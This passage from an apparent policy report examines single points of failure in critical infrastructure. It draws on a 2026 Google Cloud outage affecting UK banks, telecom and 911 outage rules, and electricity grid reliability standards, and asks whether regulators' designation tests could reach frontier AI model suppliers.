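The sudden loss of power had left many storage devices in an uncertain state, and Google delayed restarting other services to avoid losing data. It began readmitting traffic at 11:45 a.m., and by 1:08 p.m. 99.5% of customers' virtual machines were working. Google says the main disruption lasted six hours and eight minutes, though the halls were without power for only 80 minutes of that time.

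Customers in the other two zones had trouble as well. Work from the failed zone moved to those zones and used up their spare capacity, so some customers who had paid for a backup could not start it. Some of Google's control systems also depended on records in the failed zone. One product, Apigee X, should have survived because it was supposed to keep three copies of its data in separate zones, but a scheduling error had put two of them in the zone that lost power.

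This was a common-cause failure, like the AWS outage a year earlier. Neiss (2026), in *Google Cloud*, traces it to the logic both controllers shared.

Google's final list of affected services includes neither its Gemini models nor Vertex AI Prediction, which runs AI models for customers, though a 27 October version of the report named Vertex AI Prediction among the products that had unexpected problems. The outage is therefore much better evidence about banks than about AI inference.

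### Who was affected, and what regulators did

Revolut, a digital bank with around 13 million British customers, had problems with logins, card payments and cash withdrawals. Its service was still partly degraded at 5 p.m., and the Google Cloud outage also disrupted courts (Neely, 2026, *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage*). Customers of Barclays, Bank of Scotland, HSBC and Lloyds reported problems too (King, 2026, *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks*).

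Some of these reports are stronger than others. Revolut blamed the outage directly, while HSBC said only that some customers were having difficulties. People also reported trouble with Royal Mail, which said its deliveries were unaffected. ING's German bank had a fault the same day but saw no sign that an outside supplier had caused it, according to KSL's *Google Cloud outage in UK eases after impacting digital banks*.

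The FCA said that day that it was in contact with Google and the affected firms. The EBA asked Google for information, and the Treasury Committee wrote to the Bank of England and the FCA to ask about their response, the scale of the disruption and any financial harm. Seers and Howcroft (2026) report in *Europe’s financial regulators query Google over cloud outage that hit banks* that the Bank declined to comment.

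Little of what the regulators have done since is public. From 24 November to 19 January 2027, the Bank, the PRA and the FCA are consulting on how to recover the cost of overseeing critical third parties (Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026)). Google has announced most of the known repairs itself. It has corrected the controllers, rewritten the emergency procedures and frozen planned maintenance at sites with a similar layout.

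### Did designation make a difference?

Designation did not prevent the outage, but Google had been under the regime for just over three months. Its first self-assessment was due about a week before the outage, and its map of the facilities behind each service was not due until July 2027.

It is hard to say whether a fully established regime would have caught the fault. The site already tested its generators every quarter, but the fault appeared only when one supply was disconnected and the other then failed. The site could have passed every ordinary test, with both supplies connected. Regulators would have had to ask how the site behaved during maintenance, which takes some knowledge of electrical engineering or an outside expert.

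Google said the building also belonged to a third party, which it did not name. For a bank using Google's cloud, that owner was a fourth party. The EU has designated two companies that run data-centre buildings, while the UK has designated none and relies on cloud providers to manage their own suppliers. Nobody has said whether the EU has designated this owner or whether the EU bodies had ever looked at the controllers, so the outage doesn't show that the EU's approach is better.

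Designation may do more to improve communication. Google's monitoring systems alerted its engineers at 7:04 a.m., but its first public notice, in *Multiple services are experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026), came at 9:35 a.m., more than two and a half hours after the zone lost power. In Britain, Google also had to report the incident to regulators and affected customers. The regime would have a real benefit if Google's initial report reached them well before the public notice, but the time it arrived is not public.

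Revolut's customers might also have suffered less if the bank had been better prepared. Neely contrasts it with Monzo, another digital bank, which built a separate backup bank. Monzo runs its main systems on AWS and the backup on Google Cloud, so a Google outage would threaten its backup first. British regulators can compare how long Revolut's services were down with the limits the bank had set for itself, whether or not they find fault with Google.

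Google planned to check the controllers at its own similar sites by 15 November, but it has no authority over its competitors' buildings. The regulators, unlike customers, can also ask Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle whether their generators would start with one supply disconnected for repairs.

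## How did telecom regulators deal with single points of failure?

Governments had long regulated telephone companies as common carriers, which must serve everyone on reasonable terms, so regulators did not have to designate them before regulating them. But regulators knew little about how often networks failed. Later they found that companies outside their rules were handling part of each emergency call. They wrote most of their rules after particular failures.

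### A fire in one exchange

A telephone exchange in Hinsdale, a Chicago suburb of about 17,000 residents, served 42,000 local lines. It also ran 118,000 trunks, the circuits that carry calls between exchanges, and connected the area to long-distance and mobile carriers. A fire there on 8 May 1988 affected more than half a million customers, about twelve for every local line.

The fire happened on a Sunday, when the building usually had no staff and its alarms went to a technician in Springfield. It was detected at about 4:20 p.m., but the fire department did not hear of it until 4:58, according to the Office of the State Fire Marshal and Illinois Commerce Commission's *Hinsdale Central Office Fire* (1989). The fire burned for about three hours in an area of only 30 by 40 feet. Firefighters struggled to put it out because the cables were still live, and smoke ruined equipment far from the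 flames.

The exchange had diesel generators and at least four hours of battery power. These protected it against a power cut, but not against the loss of the building.

Illinois investigated and recommended changes to alarms, fire suppression and cabling. The fire did not immediately produce a national rule.

### Failures that nobody was counting

On 15 January 1990, a software flaw made AT&T's long-distance switches repeatedly crash one another for about nine hours. When one switch recovered from a fault, its messages could make its neighbours reset, and their recovery messages then made other switches reset. Every switch ran the same software, so having many of them gave little protection.

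In June 1991, two failures at opposite ends of the country cut off local service to 8 million people. They hit different telephone companies, but both involved the same supplier's software for handling the signalling messages that set up calls. That September, AT&T lost power at a New York switching centre. The failure cut off air traffic controllers' radar and radio links, and airlines cancelled or delayed 1,174 flights.

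Nobody, including the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national telecoms regulator, knew how common such failures were, so Congress's investigators at the General Accounting Office (GAO) surveyed the largest telephone companies about every outage in 1990 and 1991 that affected at least 10,000 customers for at least 15 minutes. The companies reported 1,006 outages, according to the GAO's *Interruptions of Telephone Service* (1993). Hardware faults were the most common cause, but software faults affected 37 million of the 69.3 million customers affected overall. Ten outages accounted for more than half of the total customers affected.

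In February 1992, the FCC ordered telephone companies to report any outage that affected at least 50,000 customers for 30 minutes or more. Companies had to notify the FCC within 90 minutes and send a full report within 30 days. The FCC later lowered the threshold to 30,000 customers and also required reports of outages that affected airports, emergency calls or nuclear power plants, according to the Outage Reporting and Customer Notification Team, an industry group.

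The survey gives a good idea of what each threshold would have caught in 1990 and 1991:

| Smallest outage counted | Outages | Customers affected |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 customers (the survey) | 1,006 | 69.3 million |
| 30,000 customers | 282 | 53.7 million |
| 50,000 customers | 121 | 47.6 million |

With the highest threshold, the FCC would have heard about only one outage in eight, but those outages affected more than two-thirds of the customers.

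### The threshold today

The FCC (2004) adopted the user-minute as a common measure of outages across different kinds of network. It is the number of users an outage could affect multiplied by its length in minutes. The FCC also extended outage reporting to mobile networks in 2004, partly because of failures during the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cellular Network Outage Reporting and Restoration During Disasters*.

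A company must generally report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects at least 900,000 user-minutes. The 900,000 figure is the old threshold of 30,000 customers multiplied by 30 minutes.

If a fault cuts off 20,000 telephone users, the company must report it only if it lasts at least 45 minutes, by which point it amounts to 900,000 user-minutes. A fault that cuts off 200,000 users for 20 minutes amounts to 4 million user-minutes, but the company need not report it because it is too short.

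Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Outage reporting requirements*, a cable company must report any outage of at least 30 minutes that could affect a 911 facility, regardless of how many users the outage affects. The company must notify the FCC within 120 minutes of discovering the outage.

The FCC presumes that these reports are confidential, to protect companies' commercial information. It can look for patterns across companies, but a hospital can't use the reports to compare telephone suppliers.

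### The counter that stopped emergency calls

At 11:54 p.m. Pacific time on 9 April 2014, a software counter in Englewood, Colorado, reached its limit, and emergency calls to 81 call centres in seven states began to fail.

The counter belonged to Intrado, a company that routes 911 calls for telephone companies and local governments. Its Englewood hub worked out which call centre served the caller's location. If that centre still used an older type of connection, the hub also had to reserve a trunk for the call. The software used the counter to number each reservation, up to a maximum Intrado had set when it designed the system. Once the counter reached that maximum, the hub could reserve no more trunks, and calls to centres with the older connection did not get through.

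Intrado had a second hub in Miami that could have taken over immediately, but the system did not switch automatically because it did not classify the fault as serious. The first alarms came after an hour, and a default setting classed them as low-level. Thousands more followed, grouped in a summary that did not alert the staff. Engineers also lost time on an unrelated 911 outage in Oregon. They found the real cause at about 6 a.m. and switched the calls to Miami by hand, which restored service almost at once.

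More than 6,600 calls to 911 failed, according to the FCC's *April 2014 Multistate 911 Outage* (2014). The outage affected all 39 counties of Washington State. In Washington, Minnesota and North Carolina, 88% of attempted calls failed (5,618 of 6,410). As far as the FCC could tell, nobody died as a result.

When a 911 centre loses its lines, telephone companies often send its calls to a neighbouring centre. Here that centre often depended on the same hub, so it could not receive the calls either.

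Washington State had a contract with the telephone company CenturyLink, which had hired Intrado, so Intrado was a fourth party to the call centres. Some centres rang CenturyLink and waited on hold for half an hour. CenturyLink sent a mass email at about 3 a.m., but one county reported that many of the addresses were wrong. Several Californian centres did not learn that they had lost calls until FCC staff contacted them during the investigation.

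TCS, an outside contractor that handled 911 routing for Comcast's telephone customers, did notice the problem. It saw that call centres were requesting far fewer callers' locations than the number of calls it had helped to route. It warned Comcast at 2:45 a.m., and the two companies sent later calls to TCS's own emergency centre.

Intrado then raised the counter's limit and began checking the counter every week. It also added an alarm based on the percentage of calls that got through in each 15-minute period, and made the system automatically try another hub if a call failed. The alarm was probably the most useful change because it would detect a failure from any cause, including causes the engineers had not anticipated.

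The FCC settled with both companies. CenturyLink agreed to pay $16 million, and Intrado, the contractor it had hired and whose software had failed, agreed to pay $1.4 million.

### Attaching duties to a function

The FCC had adopted reliability rules for 911 only four months before the Colorado failure. It wrote them after a derecho, a long line of violent thunderstorms, left millions of Americans without 911 service in June 2012, in some cases for days. The FCC concluded that telephone companies could largely have avoided the outages by following their own industry's best practices.

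The FCC's December 2013 rules created a category called covered 911 service providers, which included any company that provided functions such as call routing or caller location directly to an emergency call centre, or ran the last telephone exchange before one. A company became covered when it began doing this work, even if it was a specialist contractor that sold no telephone service to the public. The FCC therefore did not need to name individual companies, unlike the British Treasury, which names critical third parties.

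Each covered provider had to take reasonable measures to keep 911 reliable, and a company official had to certify every year what it had done about three things:

- **Circuit diversity:** whether it had audited its critical 911 circuits and removed any single point of failure.
- **Backup power:** whether an exchange directly serving a call centre had at least 24 hours of backup power, or 72 hours if it hosted the equipment that selected the right centre.
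- **Monitoring:** whether the links and control centres it used to watch for faults were physically separate, so that one cut could not disable them all.

A company could use other measures instead if it explained them. The FCC could order changes if it found them inadequate.

The three standards were better suited to the storm than to the Intrado failure that followed it. None of them covered what happened when software ran out of numbers, so a company could have met all three and still had a counter with the same flaw as Intrado's.

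The category also had gaps. As emergency calls moved to internet technology, new companies began to collect calls from several telephone companies and carry them to the 911 network. Those that did not serve a call centre directly could fall outside the rules. One of these collectors, Sinch, says its service covers more than 30% of the American population. Major multi-state outages have increased during the transition, and many began in parts of the network that the 2013 rules did not cover, according to the FCC's *Facilitating Implementation of Next Generation 911 Services (NG911)* (2026). Cuts to single fibre-optic cables caused some of the most recent outages.

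In June 2026, the FCC therefore extended the category of covered providers to more of the companies in between. Many of the new tests depend on whether companies share a system. For example, the operator of a caller-location server is covered if the server handles calls for two or more telephone companies. A company that supplies core routing services to a 911 authority is covered whether it owns or rents the equipment. Under the new standards for internet-based services, equipment should switch automatically to a backup in another area, and monitoring should detect disruptions automatically.

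Some telephone companies and 911 contractors, including Intrado, argued that it was too early to change the rules. The FCC answered that building reliable systems now would cost less than repairing them after the transition.

The FCC also abolished the yearly certification, which was last due on 15 October 2025 (FCC, 2025). Providers will instead file once and update the certificate within 90 days of discovering a material change. The FCC's *Small Entity Compliance Guide* (2026), dated 3 August, gives them 18 months to file after a notice that the agency had not yet issued, so the first new certificates aren't due before February 2028. Companies already covered by the 2013 duties must still meet them but no longer have to confirm every year that they do. This saves paperwork, but a yearly audit might have found a weakness that the company didn't know about.

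### Whose line gets repaired first

In the United States, the Telecommunications Service Priority programme sets in advance the order in which telephone companies make repairs. After a storm or a fire, a company may have thousands of broken circuits and too few engineers. The FCC established the programme in 1988, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency now runs it.

A hospital, police force, bank or other organisation with an important public role applies for priority on a particular circuit. Organisations outside the federal government need a federal sponsor. If the agency approves, it gives the circuit a level from 1 to 5, with 1 the most urgent. The telephone company must repair a level 1 circuit before a level 3 circuit, and both before a circuit outside the programme. The company can charge for this, but a customer can't buy a higher level.

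Priority helps only organisations that applied before the disaster, and only for the circuits they listed. It would not have helped much in April 2014. The call centres' lines were intact, but software they all shared had failed, and repairing it for one centre would have repaired it for the rest.

### Canada's agreement after the Rogers outage

On 8 July 2022, Rogers, one of Canada's three large national carriers, lost its mobile, landline and internet services across the country. The outage affected more than 12 million customers and lasted about 26 hours for many of them.

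During an upgrade, Rogers staff had removed a filter that limited how much routing information some of its equipment passed on. The excess overwhelmed the routers at the core of the network. Rogers ran its mobile and fixed services over the same core, so customers who bought both services lost both. Engineers also needed that core to reach the failed equipment remotely, and some had trouble contacting one another.

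Debit-card payments failed throughout Canada because the payment network Interac depended on Rogers. Many Rogers customers also could not call 911. A mobile phone that finds no signal from its own carrier can make an emergency call through another. But Rogers's masts were still transmitting, so many phones stayed connected to a network that could not complete the call.

Bell and Telus, the other two national carriers, offered to help. Rogers told the Canadian regulator that it could not transfer its customers because it had lost access to its own systems, and that no competitor could have absorbed its more than 10 million mobile users anyway.

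The industry minister gave the carriers 60 days to agree on a plan. In September 2022 they signed a memorandum of understanding to let one another's customers roam on their networks in an emergency, help one another with equipment and staff, and follow a common procedure for informing the public and the authorities. The regulator later began requiring carriers to notify it of a major outage within two hours.

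There is little public evidence that the agreement has shortened an outage. It probably works best when a storm destroys one carrier's masts in a single province, since the other carriers may have room for its customers there. In another national failure, the other networks could run out of capacity, just as AI providers could if all of a failed rival's customers arrived at once. Emergency calls need much less capacity, but other networks can carry them only if the failed carrier releases its customers' phones.

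Rogers also set out to separate its mobile and internet cores, and Interac set out to add a second network supplier. These changes address the single points of failure more directly because they can work without a rival's help.

### Britain names a supplier in order to remove it

The UK's Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 lets a minister designate an equipment maker because its presence in the network may endanger national security. This is nearly the opposite of the purpose of designation under the critical third parties regime, where the Treasury designates a cloud provider because banks depend on its services.

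The minister issues a notice naming the vendor, then directs particular telecom companies to restrict or stop their use of its equipment. The companies must pay for the change and can be fined up to 10% of turnover if they disobey. The vendor does not have to improve its products or keep a service running.

In October 2022, the UK government designated Huawei and directed 35 telecom companies to stop installing its equipment in 5G networks and to remove what was already there by the end of 2027. The long deadline reduced the risk that the removal would interrupt service.

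Excluding one vendor can make the others harder to replace. Without Huawei, British mobile companies depend mainly on Ericsson and Nokia for this equipment. The danger of sharing a supplier was already clear in December 2018, when an expired certificate in Ericsson software cut off mobile data for O2's customers in Britain and disrupted SoftBank's network in Japan on the same day. The British government adopted a strategy to attract more suppliers, but new ones need years to develop equipment and persuade carriers to trust it.

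The US Defense Department's order to stop using Anthropic's models was more like the Huawei directions than the British designation of Amazon or Google. The order and the directions both forced customers to leave a supplier without making the remaining suppliers more reliable.

### Did the rules prevent later failures?

It is hard to tell how many failures telecom rules have prevented. Telephone companies reported 54 large outages to the FCC in the first six months of mandatory reporting, compared with 43 in the same months of 1991 and 24 in 1990. Networks may have become less reliable, or companies may have counted more carefully once the law required it. The later rise in multi-state 911 outages is also hard to interpret, because an old exchange failure usually affected one area, while a modern routing centre can serve several states.

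Australia's experience shows that lessons from outages can take a long time to become working safeguards. On 8 November 2023, Optus, the country's second-largest carrier, lost mobile and internet service for about 10 million people. After an upgrade elsewhere in its parent company's network, a change in routing information caused about 90 Optus routers to disconnect themselves as a precaution. Routing changes had also disabled much of Rogers' national network 16 months earlier, and in both outages some phones failed to switch to another carrier for emergency calls.

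Australia's regulator found that 2,145 people could not reach Triple Zero, the emergency number, and that Optus had failed to check on the welfare of 369 of them. Optus paid more than A$12 million in penalties. A government review made 18 recommendations, including one to appoint a custodian to oversee the whole emergency-call system, and the government accepted them all.

On 18 September 2025, Optus failed again when a firewall upgrade stopped emergency calls from parts of South Australia, Western Australia and the Northern Territory for about 13 hours. This time 455 calls failed, and people died after calls for help did not get through. Parliament passed the law giving the custodian its powers only several weeks later.

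Ordinary calls kept working throughout the 2025 outage, so Optus's general monitoring gave little sign of trouble. Customers told its call centre they could not reach Triple Zero, but staff did not pass the warnings on quickly. On average, about nine emergency calls failed every 15 minutes. An alarm like the one Intrado installed in 2014, which tracks the share of emergency calls that get through, might have alerted engineers within the first hour.

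## How did electricity regulators deal with the loss of one large component?

When a power line fails, the electricity it was carrying shifts at once to the remaining lines and may overload them. Grid operators therefore have to prepare for each failure before it happens. In 1968, the American industry set up a national body to coordinate these preparations, but companies did not have to obey its rules until 2007.

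### The 1965 blackout

On 9 November 1965, five lines were carrying power from a generating station in Ontario towards Toronto. Each had a protective relay, a device that disconnects a line when it detects a dangerous current. One relay disconnected its line when the load passed 375 megawatts, a setting the operators did not know about. The other four lines took up the load and disconnected in turn, all within 2.5 seconds. The resulting power surges blacked out much of the Northeast, leaving 30 million people without power, some for 13 hours, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), which also reviews earlier failures.

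A 1967 bill in Congress would have created a council to coordinate the grid. The bill did not pass, but the utilities founded their own council in June 1968. That council, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), relied on peer pressure for almost four decades.

NERC's *Milestones* records the slow move from voluntary to mandatory reliability standards. After a blackout in New York City in 1977, Congress let the federal government propose voluntary standards, but the government never did. In 1992, NERC's trustees said that compliance should be mandatory. In 1997, two expert panels called for a law requiring it, partly because utilities that had cooperated as regional monopolies were starting to compete. A company that spent more on reliability than its rivals would bear the cost alone but share the benefit with its neighbours.

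### The N-1 criterion

The electricity industry's central rule is the N-1 criterion, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any one major component. Suppose three identical lines feed a city, and each can safely carry 400 MW.

- **The city draws 900 MW.** Each line carries 300 MW, which looks safe. But if one fails, the other two have to carry 450 MW each. Both are overloaded, and once a second line disconnects, the third can't carry 900 MW alone. The city goes dark.
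- **The city draws 800 MW.** Each line carries about 267 MW. If one fails, the other two carry 400 MW each, which is just within their limit, and the city keeps its power.

The city can therefore draw at most 800 MW through the lines, two-thirds of their combined capacity. Customers also pay for the remaining third, which they seldom use.

After a failure, the operators have to make the grid safe against the next one. With two lines left, losing another would put 800 MW on a single line, so they have to reduce the flow into the city to 400 MW. Under the policy in force in 2003, they had at most 30 minutes to do this. They could start power stations inside the city or, as a last resort, cut off some customers.

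Real grids are harder to manage because power divides among all available paths, and operators mostly can't steer it. Many control rooms use software that simulates the loss of each important component in turn and warns of any overload that would follow.

The criterion gives less protection when two components fail together. In July 1977, lightning disabled two lines on the same tower north of New York City. More lines failed over the next hour, and 9 million people lost power. Operators in a few areas therefore prepare for losing two components at once, for example where lines share a tower.

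### How Ohio lost its margin in 2003

On 14 August 2003, FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, lost a large generating unit on Lake Erie at 1:31 p.m. It did not run a simulation to see whether it could withstand another failure. At about 2:14 p.m., its control room's alarm system stopped working, and the operators did not realise this for more than an hour. Then its main lines around Cleveland and Akron began to fail:

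| Time | Line | Load as a share of its emergency limit | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:05 p.m. | Harding-Chamberlin | 44% | Touched a tree |
| 3:32 p.m. | Hanna-Juniper | 88% | Touched a tree |
| 3:41 p.m. | Star-South Canton | 93% | Touched a tree |
| 4:06 p.m. | Sammis-Star | Over 120% | Relay mistook the overload for a short circuit |

After the first line failed, FirstEnergy no longer met the N-1 criterion, but its operators did not know that the line was out. The regional coordinator should have warned them, but an analyst there had turned off the automatic timer on its monitoring software to fix a fault, and then went to lunch without turning it back on.

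The Sammis-Star failure set off a seven-minute cascade that shut down 508 generating units and cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, some of them for days. Estimates of the cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that FirstEnergy could have averted the wider blackout by disconnecting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line failed. That is about 2% of the 61,800 MW that the blackout interrupted. But FirstEnergy had no automatic system for this, and its operators did not understand their situation well enough to disconnect demand manually.

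NERC found seven violations of its standards but could not fine anyone for them. The power to fine would not alone have made FirstEnergy cut the trees, because NERC had no standard for vegetation near power lines and FirstEnergy's practice of clearing each line every five years was normal in the industry.

### The 2005 law

The task force's most important recommendation was to make the reliability rules binding. Congress did so in August 2005. The law put the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) in charge, and FERC chose NERC to write and enforce the standards. The first 83 became enforceable in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day.

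NERC drafts each standard with the industry and sends it to FERC, which can approve it or send it back. FERC can also order NERC to address a particular problem. Six regional bodies carry out audits and investigations, according to FERC's *ERO Enterprise Map by region*.

This arrangement draws on the knowledge of people who run grids, but it can be slow. After a cold spell in 2011 disabled many power stations in the Southwest, federal investigators recommended that owners protect their equipment against freezing. The first binding requirement for owners to have cold-weather plans took effect in April 2023.

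The law, set out in the U.S. Code's *Electric reliability* (2014), does not authorize NERC or FERC to order anyone to build power stations or lines, or to enforce a standard for how much capacity a region should have. States and regional grid operators make most of those decisions.

### How much spare capacity, and who pays for it

A grid that can withstand any single failure may still have too few power stations for the coldest morning of the year. Planners measure spare capacity by the reserve margin, which is the expected capacity above peak demand as a percentage of that demand. A region with a peak of 100,000 MW and 115,000 MW of capacity has a reserve margin of 15%.

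Many North American planners aim for a shortage on no more than one day in ten years. To find how much spare capacity this requires, they estimate the chance of a shortage on each day of the year and add up the results.

For example, suppose a town needs 900 MW on 20 days a year and much less on the others. Its generators produce 100 MW each, and each is out of order 5% of the time, independently of the rest. If the town has 11 generators, it runs short when three or more are out together. The chance of this is about 1.5% on each of the 20 days, or about three days in ten years. With a twelfth generator, four have to be out together, and the expected shortage falls to about half a day in ten years. The town therefore needs 12 generators, a margin of 33%. A large grid with hundreds of generators can manage with a smaller percentage margin, because separate failures average out.

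The result depends heavily on the generators failing independently. If a cold spell freezes four of the 12 generators on a high-demand day once every five years, that alone causes two days of shortage in ten years. The town would fail the standard even though its reserve margin had not changed.

Something similar happened in Texas in February 2021, when a severe cold spell hit power stations across the state. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) explains that that winter's margins counted gas-fired power stations at full output even without a guaranteed fuel supply. In the neighbouring grid to the north, fuel problems affected more than half the gas-fired capacity at the worst point. Demand was also much higher than planners had allowed for. In Texas, even the forecast for an unusually cold winter was 14% below the actual peak.

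Customers ultimately pay for spare capacity, but in different ways. Where a utility has a monopoly, state regulators usually let it include the cost in its prices. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states, uses auctions to pay power stations for being available, and can penalise those that don't perform when needed. The auctions spread the cost over everyone who uses the grid, whereas a bank that buys a backup AI service pays for it alone. Texas has relied mainly on high prices during shortages. In February 2021 these reached $9,000 per megawatt-hour, hundreds of times the usual level. The owner of a spare power station in Texas can earn a great deal during a shortage, but may earn almost nothing for years beforehand.

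### Which companies and assets count as critical

The 2005 law binds all "users, owners and operators" of the bulk power system, which is broadly the high-voltage network and the power stations that feed it. Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 4* notes that NERC set up a registry of the companies covered while the rules were becoming mandatory. Companies register for each function they perform, such as owning generators, operating transmission lines or balancing supply and demand in an area, and each standard states which functions it applies to. An investment fund that buys a large power station takes on the duties of a generator owner, much as a contractor that begins routing 911 calls takes on the duties the FCC imposes.

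NERC gives the most important assets the most protection. Its cyber-security standard CIP-002 requires owners to rate the computer systems that run the grid as high, medium or low impact. For power stations, the main threshold for medium impact is the ability to disrupt at least 1,500 MW of generation at one site within 15 minutes.

If one control system runs both 800 MW units at a power station, it can disrupt 1,600 MW and counts as medium impact. If each unit has its own control system, neither system reaches the threshold. The rule therefore encourages owners to remove a single point of failure, even if they only want less paperwork. But the two systems might run the same software and fail together, like the generator controllers at Google's London site.

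Other thresholds determine which companies the standard covers. One of them, in NERC's later version *CIP-002-8*, is 300 MW for systems that automatically disconnect customers. Such a system could cause a blackout if it acted at the wrong time.

In April 2013, attackers cut communication cables near the Metcalf substation in California and then shot at its transformers, disabling 17. Operators rerouted power and avoided a major blackout, but repairs took nearly a month. In 2014, FERC ordered NERC to write a separate standard for protecting critical substations from physical attacks, which became CIP-014.

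CIP-014 first uses a numerical screen to select substations. Those that operate at 500 kilovolts (kV) or more are selected automatically. At lower voltages, each line from 300 to 499 kV counts for 1,300 points and each line from 200 to 299 kV for 700. A substation is selected if its total exceeds 3,000 and it connects to at least three others. Three 345 kV lines give enough points (3,900), but four 230 kV lines do not (2,800).

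The owner then simulates the complete loss of each substation that passed. If the loss could make the grid unstable or start a cascade of failures, the owner has to assess the threats to the site and protect it. An outside reviewer checks the simulation.

CIP-014 identifies substations that matter to the whole grid, but not all those that matter to the people nearby. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut off about 45,000 customers, some for four days. Neither was the kind of site CIP-014 was meant to protect, because their loss did not threaten the wider grid, but a hospital in the county would still have needed its generators.

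### Reaching suppliers through their customers

Under the 2005 law, a company that sells control software to a utility doesn't count as an owner, operator or user of the grid. FERC and NERC therefore can't regulate it as a supplier, and instead regulate the utility that buys the software. The Bank of England and its fellow regulators, by contrast, can now oversee Amazon as a supplier.

The CIP-013 standard, in force since October 2020, requires utilities to have a plan for managing the security risks of buying equipment and software for their more important systems. For example, the plan must address how suppliers will report security incidents, disclose weaknesses in their products and control their staff's remote access.

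If a supplier refuses to accept such terms, NERC can't penalise it. CIP-013 doesn't require utilities to renegotiate existing contracts or hold them responsible when a supplier breaks its promises. The approach works best when the customer has bargaining power. A large utility ordering a custom control system can insist on a clause about incidents, but a small rural cooperative has little hope of changing Microsoft's standard cloud contract.

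NERC's other security standards are also hard to apply to clouds, because they were written for utilities that can identify the computers running their equipment and show auditors which people can enter the room. In a public cloud, work moves between servers, and the cloud company controls the building. Utilities have therefore largely kept real-time control of important assets on their own computers. This has probably protected the grid from some cloud outages, though that was not the purpose of the rules.

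The separation may not last. Standards that took effect in 2024 made it easier for utilities to store sensitive information in a cloud, and NERC began a project in 2023 on rules for wider cloud use. If utilities move more important work there, they will still be responsible for equipment they can't inspect.

A utility might already use a cloud service to forecast the next day's demand. If that service failed during a cold spell, the control room would keep working, but its operators would know less about how many power stations they needed.

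### Deciding whom to cut off

When supply falls short, operators disconnect some customers to save the rest of the grid, which is called load shedding. North American grids run at 60 cycles per second, and if demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls too far, power stations disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse and can black out the whole grid.

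In planned load shedding, the grid operator orders a reduction of a given size and local power companies choose which circuits to switch off, ideally in rotation so that nobody is without power for long. Relays disconnect other circuits automatically when the frequency drops, for emergencies that develop too fast for people to respond. The task force on the 2003 blackout recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation when they shed load under approved rules, since fear of blame could make them hesitate.

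Local power companies avoid switching off circuits that serve hospitals, police stations and other critical customers. They usually switch whole circuits, so homes near a hospital may keep their power too, and all of the cuts fall on customers on other circuits.

The Texas grid sets aside circuits carrying at least 25% of demand for automatic shedding. If another 30% is on exempt circuits, that leaves 45% for planned cuts. To reduce demand by 28%, about the most that Texas needed in 2021, local companies would have to keep roughly 62% of the available circuits off at a time. With perfect rotation, each household on those circuits would have power for about nine hours a day. In practice, companies struggled to rotate the cuts, and some people had no power for up to four days.

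### The gas sites missing from the Texas lists

Early on 15 February 2021, so many Texas power stations failed that the state's grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), came close to losing the entire grid. The frequency fell so low that about 17,000 MW of generation would have disconnected if it had stayed there for nine minutes. ERCOT's operators ordered enough power cuts to bring it back up after a little over four minutes. By that evening they had cut 20,000 MW of demand, and the cuts lasted almost three days. More than 4.5 million people lost power during the storm. At least 210 people died, most of them from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

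Many Texas power stations burn natural gas, and the sites that produce and process the gas often need electricity. According to FERC and NERC, local power companies had not protected most of the gas sites the two bodies surveyed from load shedding, either by listing them as critical or in some other way. When the companies switched off circuits, some of these sites lost power and sent less gas to the power stations, which made the electricity shortage worse.

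ERCOT did not foresee this, partly because the local companies chose the circuits. Those companies did not necessarily know which gas sites supplied which power stations.

Complete lists would probably have made the shortage smaller, though it is hard to say by how much, and Texas would still have had a serious one. Gas production had begun to fall a week before the load shedding started, mainly because of the cold. Freezing equipment caused 44% of the failures at generating units across Texas and neighbouring states, while problems with gas supply caused 27%. Loss of power accounted for 15% of the decline in gas processing on 14 February, before any load shedding, and for 21% three days later. The weather also brought down power lines, and FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) concluded that the exact effect of load shedding on gas sites was unknown.

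The federal report on the 2011 cold spell had already listed load shedding as one of three main causes of lost gas production, along with frozen wells and icy roads. But in Texas a gas company generally had to apply for critical status, and many had not.

A power company can easily identify hospitals as critical customers because their importance is obvious. A gas compressor in an empty field is harder to spot, but it matters because it supplies a power station. To find it, someone has to trace what the power station needs, and repeat the work when its suppliers change. A list of critical customers that omits such dependencies can fail even if every site on it keeps its power. In Denton, the loss of gas forced officials to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations.

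In June 2021, Texas passed a law that required regulators to map the state's electricity supply chain and designate critical gas facilities. They could not exempt every well from emergency power cuts, because each exempt circuit leaves fewer to switch off. The case for exempting a processing plant that supplies several power stations is much stronger than the case for exempting a small well whose loss would hardly affect the grid.

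## Would existing designation tests reach the companies behind frontier models?

Financial regulators in Britain and the EU already oversee the largest clouds that host frontier models, but they don't yet seem to oversee any company for supplying the models themselves. On 17 November 2026, the UK Treasury added five suppliers to the four clouds it had designated in July. The five include the asset manager BlackRock and the data company Bloomberg (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). The other three probably don't include OpenAI or Anthropic, which would have been bigger news than BlackRock or Bloomberg. In the EU, direct oversight of specialist AI developers had not begun by 2 December, but officials meeting in Paris that day indicated that it was likely (Business Quarter, *European regulators consider direct AI supervision*,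 2026).

A company can qualify without owning data centres. The EU's list includes the software company SAP and the consultancy Accenture. The Treasury has designated BlackRock, which sells other investors a portfolio-management system called Aladdin that runs on Microsoft's cloud. If Aladdin is the reason for the designation, the Treasury has already designated a company in much the same position as Anthropic, whose service also runs on other companies' machines.

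### What the Treasury Committee asked for

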